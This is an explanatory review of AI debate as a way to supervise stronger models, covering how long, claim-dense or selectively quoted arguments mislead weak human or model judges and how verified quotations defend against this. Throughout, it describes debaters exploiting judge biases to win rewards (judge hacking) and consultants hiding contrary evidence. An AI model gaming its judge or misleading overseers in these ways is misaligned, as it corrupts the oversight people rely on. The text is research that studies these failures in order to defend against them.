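# How long arguments mislead weak judges in AI debate, and what defends against it

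## How a weaker judge decides a debate

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot settle alone. Two AI models, the debaters, argue in writing for or against an answer. The judge, who can be a person or a smaller model, knows less than the debaters or is less able. The judge reads the transcript and decides who won. This verdict can also serve as the reward in training, so the debaters learn to argue in whatever way wins.

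*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way past a limit of human feedback. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their outputs, which works as long as the raters can recognise a good output. Some outputs have flaws too subtle for a rater to notice, but a second model rewarded for finding those flaws might point them out. The judge still has limited time and skill, so a debater may win by writing more than the judge can weigh. The effect of length on the verdict depends on who speaks, what the judge can see and what the verdict is for.

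### The game

In the original game, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads everything and picks the winner. The judge might be told, for example, to choose the agent "who said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss, and neither benefits from leaving the other's false statements unchallenged.

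In the paper's example, Alice and Bob are asked for the best place to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no more arguments that it expects to change the judge's mind.

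Debate relies on the hope, which Irving and colleagues stated as a claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, honesty is the winning strategy, and self-play (training a model against copies of itself) should lead the debaters to it. They supported the claim with an idealised argument from complexity theory, but said that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

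Short statements were part of this design from the start. The points and counterpoints that bear on the holiday question form a large tree, and a debate follows a single path down it. That only works if a debater can win by refuting one point in the opponent's case. If debaters were penalised for leaving points unanswered, as they are in human competitive debating, the transcript would grow towards covering the whole tree. Short statements were also meant to make debate safer, because a strong model might manipulate a person through text alone, and Irving and colleagues thought one short sentence was unlikely to be enough.

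"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate only on images, not language. The judge was a small classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. Two agents saw the whole image, claimed different digits, and took turns revealing one pixel each. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. With six pixels chosen in debate, the honest agent won 88.9% of games, even though the liar won if the judge picked any of the nine wrong digits. Much of the gain came from making the liar name its digit at the start. When it could change its digit during the game, the honest agent won 74.4% of games. The agents could reveal only real pixels from the image, whereas debaters using language can also make false statements.

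### Assigned answers, proposer and critic, and consultancy

Later experiments with language models have mostly used two kinds of debate. In one, the experimenter assigns one debater the right answer to defend and the other a wrong one. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran such debates for three rounds on questions about science-fiction stories. In each round, both debaters wrote at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds. The judge then chose between the two answers.

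The other kind of debate has unequal roles. A proposer works out an answer, a critic assesses or attacks it, and the judge decides whether the answer is correct. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used this format for mathematics problems. They sampled the judge eight times on each transcript. The proposer's reward was the share of votes it won, and the critic's was the remainder. If six of eight votes accept the solution, the proposer gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critic may agree with the proposer, while the prompts in Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization* forbid it to concede. In some versions, the proposer can also reply to the critique in a rebuttal.

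Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues to the judge without an opponent, to find out what the opponent contributes. The comparison comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). They made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. They meant consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, where a rater faces one persuasive source and cannot tell whether it is truthful. They also doubled the consultant's text limit so that the judge had as much argument to read per round as in a debate, since a difference between the two conditions might otherwise only reflect the amount of text.

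This kind of consultancy is an easy baseline to beat because the consultant argues for a wrong answer half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore also studied open consultancy, where the consultant argues for the answer it chooses itself. Their judges were about equally likely to believe the consultant whether its answer was right or wrong. Training the consultant on those verdicts would reinforce its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

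### What makes a judge weak

Experimenters do not have superhuman debaters for every task, so they handicap the judge instead. The kind of handicap they choose changes how an argument's length can affect the judge.

The judge's most common handicap is missing information. In the experiments of Khan and colleagues, the debaters could read the story, which was typically about 7,000 tokens (word fragments) long, but the judge, though otherwise as capable, could not. Michael and colleagues used the same setup with human debaters and judges. Each debater could quote at most 250 characters per turn, so a round revealed no more than about 1.8% of an average story. A longer transcript can help a judge with this handicap, because it may contain facts the judge can't get any other way.

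A judge can also have all the information but lack the ability to use it. Elasky and colleagues showed their judges the whole problem and the whole proposed answer. In one pairing, on abstract grid puzzles, the debater solved 62.5% of the problems unaided and the judge solved 12.5%. This kind of judge has trouble checking reasoning, and a longer argument gives it more to check.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) limited their judges' time in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. The judges could open the passage, usually a story of about 5,000 words, but had 90 seconds for both the passage and the arguments, so reading more of the arguments left less time for the story. Michael and colleagues applied a milder version of this pressure by deducting a little from the judge's score for each further round the judge asked for.

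How much debate helps a judge depends on the judge's handicap. Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared debate with letting the judge answer unaided. Debate helped judges who lacked the source article, except the weakest judge model, and gave small or no gains when judge and debaters saw the same material. People and small models are also not interchangeable as judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate scientific and technological topics that few people know well. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

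### A verdict or a reward

One way to use a debate is to run it and act on the verdict. The results in the last few paragraphs all concern that use. Irving and colleagues instead intended debate for training, where the debates happen while the model is learning and afterwards the model answers questions directly, without a debate.

Suppose a judge slightly favours whichever side writes more. If the debaters have not been trained against this judge, the bias may lead to a few wrong verdicts. But training makes winning behaviour a little more common at each step, so over thousands of steps the debaters can learn to exploit the bias by writing more. This is called judge hacking. A debater wins more verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors, and the verdicts become less accurate. A judge's accuracy with untrained debaters can therefore overstate its accuracy with trained ones.

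Because training is expensive, many experiments use best-of-N sampling instead. The model writes N versions of an argument, the judge or a stand-in scores each one, and the experimenter keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger N selects more strongly for whatever scores well, so if long arguments get higher scores, best-of-N will produce long arguments even if nobody asked for them. Khan and colleagues used N up to 16, with a separate model scoring persuasiveness. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, applied the procedure to both sides. It drew 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, then picked the solutions that held up best against their most damaging critiques.

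Best-of-N is a weaker test than training. It only selects among outputs the model already produces, so a trick the model never uses unprompted will not appear in 50 samples. The model also cannot learn a trick on one question and reuse it on the next. Best-of-N can still expose flaws in some judges. On a set of programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered the share of its solutions that were correct.

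### Measuring success

Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the truth. It works well for debates with assigned answers, where one side is always right and guessing scores 50%. Proposer accuracy is the share of the proposer's answers that are correct, whether or not the judge accepts them. It ultimately matters most for training, because people will use the proposer's answers.

With a proposer and a critic, plain judge accuracy can mislead, because right and wrong answers are rarely equal in number. Take a proposer that gives 100 answers, 80 of them correct, and a lenient judge:

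| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 76 (true positives, TP) | 4 (false negatives, FN) |
| Answer is wrong | 16 (false positives, FP) | 4 (true negatives, TN) |

The judge is right 80 times out of 100, the same score it would have got by accepting every answer unread. It accepted 16 of the 20 wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues point out that false positives like these do the most harm when a judge's verdicts are used as a reward, because they teach a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false negative only withholds reward from a good answer.

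In their 2026 training experiments Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which draws on all four cells:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{A \times C \times W \times R}}$$

Under the root, A and R are the numbers of answers the judge accepts and rejects, and C and W are the numbers that are correct and wrong. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge, about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and negative for one that is wrong more often than chance. For the lenient judge, the numerator is 76 × 4 − 16 × 4 = 240 and the denominator is √(92 × 80 × 20 × 8), or about 1,085, which gives 0.22. A judge that accepted 64 of the correct answers and only 4 of the wrong ones would also be 80% accurate, but its MCC would be 0.51. Kenton and colleagues treat a fall in MCC during training as the sign of hacking. The MCC can fall because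 the proposer gets bad answers accepted or because the critic gets good ones rejected.

Proposer accuracy can rise even when the judge does badly. Suppose a harsh critic makes the judge so cautious that it accepts only 40% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. With the same 80 correct answers in 100, the judge is right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But a correct answer receives four times the reward of a wrong one on average, so training still favours correct answers. A report that a debate method "works" may therefore mean that the judge's verdicts improved or that the proposer's answers did, and either can improve without the other.

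### The length of the transcript and the length of the argument

Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over whether a proof is correct, where the proof is thousands of pages long and in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. Alice says the proof is wrong and that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8, on page 1729. Bob answers that the lemma follows from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6. They keep narrowing the dispute until it comes down to one inference that the judge can check without understanding most of the words in it. Alice cannot switch to another lemma because she has already committed to where the first mistake is. OpenAI's plain-language account of debate describes the same narrowing as the way to proceed when the full reasoning is too large to show to people.

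The transcript of that debate might fill a page, while the argument behind it fills thousands, and either length can change without the other. Bob could pad the reply about Lemma 23.8 to ten thousand words without making the proof any longer. A limit of 100 words per turn would stop the padding, but might also cut an explanation the judge needed. If the proof contains an error that Alice cannot locate after a long search, because every lemma looks sound on its own, shortening Bob's replies would not help her find it.

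## Why a longer argument can win without being better

Extra words can change a verdict in two ways. The judge may take length as a sign of quality, or the longer side may make more claims than its opponent can answer and the judge can check. Most experiments measure both effects together, because a longer argument usually contains more claims.

### When the judge takes length for quality

Verbosity bias is a judge's tendency to favour the longer argument when the extra length adds nothing of substance. A simple model shows when it changes the outcome. Suppose the chance that debater A beats debater B depends only on the difference in quality between their arguments and on the ratio of their lengths:

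$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = (q_A - q_B) + b \, \ln\frac{L_A}{L_B}$$

Each q is the quality the judge would assign to an argument if both were equally long, and each L is an argument's word count. The number b measures the length bias, so length has no effect when b is 0. When z is 0, each side is equally likely to win.

Suppose, for illustration, that B defends the right answer and argues slightly better, so that the quality difference is −0.4. At equal length, A wins 40% of the time. If A then doubles its word count and the judge has b = 1, z rises by ln 2, or 0.69, from −0.4 to 0.29. A now wins 57% of the time without making a better case. About one and a half times B's length would have been enough for A to win half the time.

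Length matters much less when one argument is far better than the other. If B's lead were 2 instead of 0.4, B would win 88% of debates at equal length and still win 79% after A doubled its word count. A would have to write more than seven times as much as B to have an even chance. Length is more likely to change the result of close debates, where judges are already inconsistent. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed judge models the same pair of answers in both orders and counted how often the verdicts disagreed. When the answers came from six models of very different ability, Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on 7% of pairs and GPT-5-Chat on 14%. When all the answers came from one model, the figures were 25% and 44%. The figure for human annotators rose from 15% to 33%. Feng and colleagues did not measure length in this comparison,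 but a small bias is enough to change the verdict of a judge this inconsistent. Training also tends to produce close debates, because the judge compares many outputs of the same model.

In this model, the advantage from length depends only on the ratio of the two arguments' lengths. If B doubles its word count too, the advantage disappears, but the judge then has twice as much to read. Each doubling adds the same advantage, so going from 100 words to 200 helps a debater as much as going from 200 to 400.

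Evaluators already use a regression of this kind to correct for length. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), Dubois and colleagues proposed a "length-controlled win rate" in 2024. They fit a model of the judge's preferences with a term for length, then remove that term to estimate which answer the judge would have preferred if length had no effect.

### How biased model judges are

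In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described verbosity bias in language models that judged chat assistants, according to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026). Recent measurements differ on how much of the bias remains.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers with verdicts from human experts. For every judge, the correlation between the answers' difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011, and they concluded that verbosity bias is now small.

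In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) instead tried to hold quality fixed by pairing 50 answers with expanded versions about 2.8 times as long, written so that an unbiased judge should call a tie. Each judge's score is the share of its verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one. Norman and colleagues had also tested all five of Soumik's judges, so the table shows both measures for each. The last column estimates how often a debater would win an otherwise even debate if it wrote twice as much as its opponent. These estimates come from applying the logistic model to Soumik's scores, counting a tie as half a win.

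| Judge | Correlation of length with verdict, MT-Bench | Preference for the expanded answer | Estimated win rate at double the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | 46% |

The correlations don't distinguish between these judges, but the controlled pairs show sharp differences. This is probably because quality varies along with length in MT-Bench, so a judge that rewards padding in some pairs and penalizes rambling in others can end up with a correlation near zero. The controlled test is more relevant to debate because it measures the effect of extra words when the case is no better, but it is small. Llama's margin of 22 verdicts out of 50 is unlikely to be luck, while Claude's preference for brevity is a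 margin of only six, which could be.

A larger set of natural comparisons supports the controlled result. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, includes many pairs of answers that human annotators rated as ties. When a judge model picked a winner in one of these pairs, it chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time, from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. The benchmark also compares each judge's preference for longer answers with the annotators' preference. Llama 3.3 70B favoured longer answers by 9.9 points more than the annotators did and GPT-4o-mini by 11.3 points more, while two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured them by about 2 points less. The average difference between judges and annotators was 4.7 points, and it rose to 6.5 without the three least valid judges, so poor judging in general does not explain the bias.

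That comparison uses people as the baseline, but people also prefer longer answers. When judging relevance in Hindi, the annotators preferred the longer answer 85.6% of the time. A judge trained to match their ratings would learn that preference and still score as unbiased by that comparison.

Developers who try to remove the bias can overshoot. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models, which score outputs during training in place of a human rater, preferred correct solutions to school mathematics problems over incorrect ones. Some solutions were rewritten to be two or three times as long. An older model based on DeBERTa chose correctly 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was the verbose one, but only 49.5% when it was concise. Four newer models had the opposite bias. One of them, from AllenAI, was right 81.2% of the time when the correct solution was concise and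 56.2% when it was verbose. A debater trained against that model would learn to be brief, but its brevity would be no better evidence of the truth than padding.

### Longer explanations make people more confident

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) directly measured how length affects people. In one experiment, 179 participants read a model's answer to a question with an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34 words. Some explanations gave only the answer and said how sure the model was.

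Steyvers and colleagues found that participants were more confident in an answer after a short explanation than after none, and most confident after a long one. But the participants did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their chance of rating a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where 0.5 is guessing.

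The explanations came from models that are now old, and most participants knew little about the multiple-choice subjects. The participants also saw explanations from only one model, which makes the setup closer to consultancy than to debate. The added confidence might cancel out if two debaters both write at length, but if only one does, the result suggests that it would gain credibility whether or not it is right.

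### More claims than anyone can check

Even a judge who doesn't prefer longer arguments can lose track of one. Suppose each debater has 150 words per turn. Debater A makes ten 15-word claims, such as "The witness changed her account twice before the trial, and the log contradicts both versions." To refute a claim, debater B has to identify it, cite the evidence and explain how the evidence conflicts with it. If this takes 50 words, B can refute three claims and has to leave seven unanswered.

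The outcome depends on how the judge treats the seven unanswered claims. A judge who counts surviving claims will put A ahead by seven to nothing, even if B's three refutations were perfect. If one refutation can win the debate, as Irving and colleagues intended, B needs only 50 words, provided it picks a false claim that A's case depends on. A lie still takes fewer words to make than to refute, 15 against 50, so the honest side relies on the judge to penalize a single exposed lie heavily.

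Now suppose the judge does some checking of its own. One of A's ten claims is false, and the judge has time to check three, chosen at random. The chance of finding the false one is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{9}{3}}{\binom{10}{3}} = 1 - \frac{84}{120} = 30\%$$

If A makes thirty claims and still only one is false, the judge's chance of finding it by checking three claims falls to 10%. The judge would have to check nine claims to get back to 30%.

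A gets this protection by adding true claims. If A kept the same share of falsehoods and told three lies among thirty claims, three random checks would find at least one of them 28% of the time, almost as often as before. With only one lie among thirty, three checks miss it 90% of the time. A judge who takes three passed checks as a sign that the other claims are true would then trust A more.

An honest opponent who knows which claim is false can help here by pointing to it, so the judge no longer has to search. A consultancy has no opponent to do this. But B's help is not enough if A's case rests on more than three false claims, or if B cannot find the error either, as with an obfuscated argument. It also depends on whether the judge checks claims rather than merely repeating them, and can settle the point once B raises it.

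Apart from any preference for length, language models also have trouble evaluating longer arguments. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) had models evaluate arguments from online debates. With plain instructions, they did best on the shortest quarter of arguments, worse on longer ones, and slightly better again on the longest. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap.

### Messages dense with claims persuade more

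Experiments on political persuasion have tested the effect of letting one side make far more claims than a person would. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed British policy questions by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated their agreement with a position before and after. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters. The AI shifted opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point scale. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with the debaters' 54, and arrived almost at once.

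In a second study, the researchers gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching and instructed a version of the AI to write short messages with human-like delays. The unrestricted AI still beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points. The restricted AI tied with them (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Its messages were about 55 words, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Because the restriction changed both length and speed, the study does not show how much of the AI's lost advantage came from length alone.

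The number of claims appears to matter more than the number of words. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. When Hackenburg and colleagues put claims and words into the same model, claims had the stronger association with persuasion. If that carries over to debate, many short assertions are a greater risk to a human judge than padding is.

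These are correlations between group averages. Coaching led the debaters to make 54% more claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5), which could be chance. This is consistent with the correlations, because 54% is a small increase compared with the AI's lead in claims. Cutting the AI from 37 claims to 12 lowered its persuasiveness by 4.2 points. If persuasion grows with the logarithm of the number of claims, that rate predicts a gain of about 1.6 points for the debaters, well within the interval.

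Several things could explain why more claims persuade. Each claim might add a little weight, or having more claims might make the reader more likely to find one that appeals to them. A third possibility, from the psychology of persuasion, is that people take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, which they can do even if they cannot or will not weigh each one. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data do not distinguish between these explanations.

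Their follow-up does bear on the third explanation. Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade faster, so if quantity had merely impressed readers, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders'. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect, which is mild evidence against the cue explanation because both remaining effects were small.

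Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate also had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether the reader felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

Denser messages may also contain a larger share of errors. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that the amount of checkable information was the best predictor of a model's persuasiveness. 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the models with the densest information tended to be less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o followed a prompt to persuade through information, only 62% of its claims were accurate.

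Newer models may make more claims even when the prompt is the same. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot made 2.01 checkable claims per message, nearly three times the 0.70 that Hackenburg's team reported in 2025 with the same persuasion prompt. The newer model is the likely explanation, but nobody tested the two models side by side.

None of these conversations was a debate. No opponent pointed out errors, and nobody asked the readers to find the truth. The conversations show what a debater could gain from a flood of claims if the opponent failed to answer them.

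### Verbosity in debates with human judges

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had models debate each other about four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one model accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both sides recounted facts from the story, made their accusation, and then gave a rebuttal. The judges read only the debate, not the story, and received a $0.50 bonus if they correctly identified which side was accusing the culprit.

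Each story had one plain debate. Liu and colleagues made manipulated versions by rewriting one side's accusation and rebuttal to exploit a particular weakness in human judgment, leaving the other side's turns unchanged. They manipulated the side accusing the culprit in half of the versions and the side accusing the innocent suspect in the other half, so a shift towards the manipulated side was not necessarily a shift towards the wrong answer. Four interventions, two sides and two variants gave 16 manipulated debates per story, or 64 in total, alongside the 4 plain ones. After exclusions, mostly for reading implausibly fast, 369 participants remained, each of whom had judged one debate.

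| Intervention | What the manipulated side did | Shift towards it, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one early fact as the point of comparison | +9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Relied on a fallacy such as a false dilemma | +7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Restated ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms | +7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Added a second reason, with its own facts and explanation | +11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
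| All four together | | +8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The combined shift is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). Verbosity has the largest estimate, but its interval includes zero, and the study gives no reason to think it works better than the others. Only 72 people judged a verbose debate, and halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many.

The combined figure of 8.6 points averages over a large difference between first and second speakers. The side that spoke first won 66.9% of verdicts when it was the manipulated side and 49.7% when its opponent was, and the combined figure is half of that gap. Speaking first was an advantage even in the plain debates, where the first speaker won 70.8% of verdicts. Manipulation therefore seems to have helped the second speaker a great deal and the first speaker not at all. But only 72 judges saw plain debates, so that baseline is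 imprecise, and the study leaves open whether a first speaker gains anything from these tactics. The overall shift doesn't depend on the baseline, because it comes from comparing the two manipulated groups.

#### The extra reason

The verbose versions are a poor test of length alone. The plain accusation had three sentences, which gave a conclusion, the facts and the reasoning. The verbose one added two more, which gave further facts from the story and explained why they also pointed to the suspect. The rebuttal grew in the same way, from five sentences to seven. A judge who found the verbose side more convincing may have been responding to the second piece of evidence.

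One participant read a debate about a stolen diamond necklace in which the verbose side accused a colonel in a baggy suit. The colonel was innocent, and the real culprit's heels had left marks in the bedroom carpet. The participant said the verbose side was more persuasive because the suit's large pockets gave the colonel somewhere to hide the necklace. The pockets were the second of two reasons the researchers had prepared for accusing the colonel, so the content of the added material, rather than its length, seems to have persuaded this judge.

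The opponent never got to answer the added reason, because its turns were written for the plain debate, where that reason did not appear. In a live debate, it could have replied that a suspect with large pockets need not be a thief. Unanswered claims could therefore explain Liu and colleagues' result at least as well as verbosity bias could. Separating the two explanations would require a version with the same facts in more words, and an opponent that could respond.

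#### Selection by model judges

Liu and colleagues also filtered the manipulated debates they generated. They showed each one to six language models and kept it only if, compared with the plain debate, at least one model's verdict moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated it again. In the necklace story, two of the six models identified the culprit from the plain debate. In the versions the researchers kept, four or five models did so when the side accusing the culprit was verbose, and one or none did when the other side was.

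The 8.6 points are therefore an estimate for manipulations that had already worked on some judge, not for jargon or verbosity in general. This may be the more useful number for training, which also keeps whatever wins. The procedure resembles a mild form of best-of-N with language models in place of the human judge, and the selected tactics still moved people in the same direction.

#### How many judges noticed

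After giving their verdict, participants said whether they had noticed biased debating and, if so, on which side and of what kind. Of those who had read a verbose debate, 61.1% reported some bias, but so did 48.6% of those who had read a plain one. Only 34.7% of those who had read a verbose debate correctly named the verbose side, and 20.8% also identified the verbosity. Verbosity was still the easiest of the four kinds of bias to recognise, as only 11.1% of participants identified the right kind across all four.

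People who correctly named the manipulated side had voted for it less often than the rest, 48% compared with 63%. This may not mean that awareness protects a judge. They were asked which side was manipulated only after they had voted, so they may have just named the side they had voted against. They also identified the culprit about as often as the rest, 52% compared with 51%.

Across the study, judges were right only about 52% of the time, little better than guessing. In the logistic model, an influence unrelated to quality has the most effect near 50%. Judges who could follow the clues better might be harder to sway, but Liu and colleagues' experiment gives no estimate for such judges.

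### When favouring the longer argument makes sense

Extra length is often useful, most obviously to a judge who cannot read the source. It can also make an answer complete. In Soumik's study, all five judges also compared 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, and they correctly preferred the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did so without favouring the expanded answers in the other test, so a judge can value completeness without rewarding padding.

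Length and information are hard to separate in ordinary text. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes a 2024 analysis that split an answer's win rate into a part that does not depend on length and a part that reflects how much information the answer contains. Longer answers won mainly because they contained more information. Removing a preference for length can therefore also remove a preference for information. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Bu and colleagues found in 2025 that two methods of making reward models less sensitive to length also made them less accurate overall. On prompts where human annotators favoured the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled.

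How well length guides a judge depends on how often the longer or more detailed answer is right, and that can change. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examined models that judge answers about images. These models tend to prefer the more informative answer, sometimes without relying much on the image. That answer was the wrong choice in 32% of the original pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers adjusted the data so that it was the wrong choice in half of the pairs, accuracy fell to just above chance. A debater with the wrong answer can cause the same change by giving as much detail as its honest opponent.

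## Giving the judge evidence it can check

One defence against long arguments is to have debaters support their claims with evidence the judge can check, such as an exact quotation from a source or an input that makes a program fail. A judge who can confirm one decisive fact does not have to weigh the rest of the argument, and padding the argument does not change the result of the check.

Researchers have tried giving the judge checkable evidence in two settings. In the first, the judge can't see the source text, but software can check the debaters' quotations against it. In the second, the judge sees the whole problem and usually has to check the evidence itself, which has proved much less reliable.

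### How quote verification works

In the debates about hidden stories that Khan and colleagues ran, a debater with the wrong answer could have invented a plot in which that answer was right. To prevent this, they used a quotation tool that works in three steps:

1. The debater puts tags around each quotation.
2. Software strips the punctuation and capital letters from the quotation and the story, then searches the story for exactly those words in that order. It labels the quotation "verified" if it finds them and "unverified" if it doesn't.
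3. The judge reads the argument with the labels in place, under instructions to trust only verified quotations. Human judges saw verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow.

If a story contains the sentence "The captain never reached the station" and a debater quotes it as "The captain reached the station", the check labels the quotation unverified. The check skips quotations without tags, and the judge is supposed to treat those as unverified too.

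At first the judge did not follow the third step, and with the early prompts it believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones. Khan and colleagues found this by tampering with finished transcripts on 150 questions, either removing one side's tags or relabelling its verified quotations as unverified. The judge's accuracy stayed about the same whichever side they tampered with. They then rewrote the prompt to explain the labels more explicitly. Accuracy was now high when they tampered with the side arguing for the wrong answer and low when they tampered with the other side, so the judge was using the labels, though it still sometimes believed unverified quotations.

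Quotations can also make a transcript longer. Michael and colleagues capped the length of quotations, but *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) used a similar verification system with no cap. Radhakrishnan planned to penalise debaters if they started quoting much more of the passage, but the amount they quoted stayed roughly constant during training. The judge trained alongside them, and its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments stayed at about 67%. These results cover only 50 training steps, so they provide little evidence about whether debaters would learn to quote excessively in a longer run.

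### True quotations can still mislead

The software confirms only that the words appear in the story. If the story reads "Nobody on the ship believed that Hale had stolen the map," a debater could quote "Hale had stolen the map" and have it labeled as verified. Because the software ignores punctuation, a debater could also turn a character's question, "Hale stole the map?", into a statement. A complete and accurate quotation can mislead too, for example if the character who says it is lying.

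In a debate, the opponent has also read the story and can quote the rest of the sentence. A judge in a consultancy has to get it from the consultant. Khan and colleagues examined all 161 wrong verdicts among the 953 that people gave in their main test. The judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates, for different reasons:

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Share of consultancy errors | Share of debate errors |
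|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a consultant with the wrong answer | 74% | – |
| Debater or consultant with the right answer chose poor quotations | 13% | 67% |
| Debater with the right answer did not respond adequately to its opponent | – | 26% |
| Quotations could not easily show the right answer | 5% | 26% |
| Judge misread the transcript or missed key evidence | 11% | 25% |

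An error could have more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

The misleading consultants quoted real passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided those that would have disproved it. When judges asked for contrary evidence and got none, they could not tell whether the consultant was hiding it or none existed. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Michael and colleagues had found the same problem with human consultants, who caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

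An opponent can solve this problem only if it finds the right passage. In most of the debates that judges got wrong, the opponent had quoted poorly, even though the story often contained a sentence that plainly settled the question. In a quarter of the errors, the judge overlooked or misread part of the transcript. A longer transcript would make such mistakes more likely.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) makes this point more generally. A protocol can ensure that every statement is accurate, and even that the verdict is right, without controlling what else the transcript leads the judge to believe, because the debater still chooses which true things to include and how to frame them.

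### What verified quotations achieved

Khan and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, a dataset of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. They kept the questions that every reader answered correctly with unlimited time but that fewer than half answered correctly with 45 seconds to look at the text. The judge had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. GPT-4-Turbo played the debaters and the consultant, with best-of-16 sampling to make its arguments more persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo was also the model judge, and 21 people judged the same 47 questions.

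| What the judge saw | Accuracy of model judge | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

GPT-4-Turbo was right 92.5% of the time when it read the story itself, so debate recovered more than half of the accuracy the model judge lost by not seeing the story.

Debate's advantage did not come from giving the judge more to read, because debate and consultancy transcripts had the same 900-word limit. In each of three rounds, the two debaters could write up to 150 words each, and the single consultant could write up to 300.

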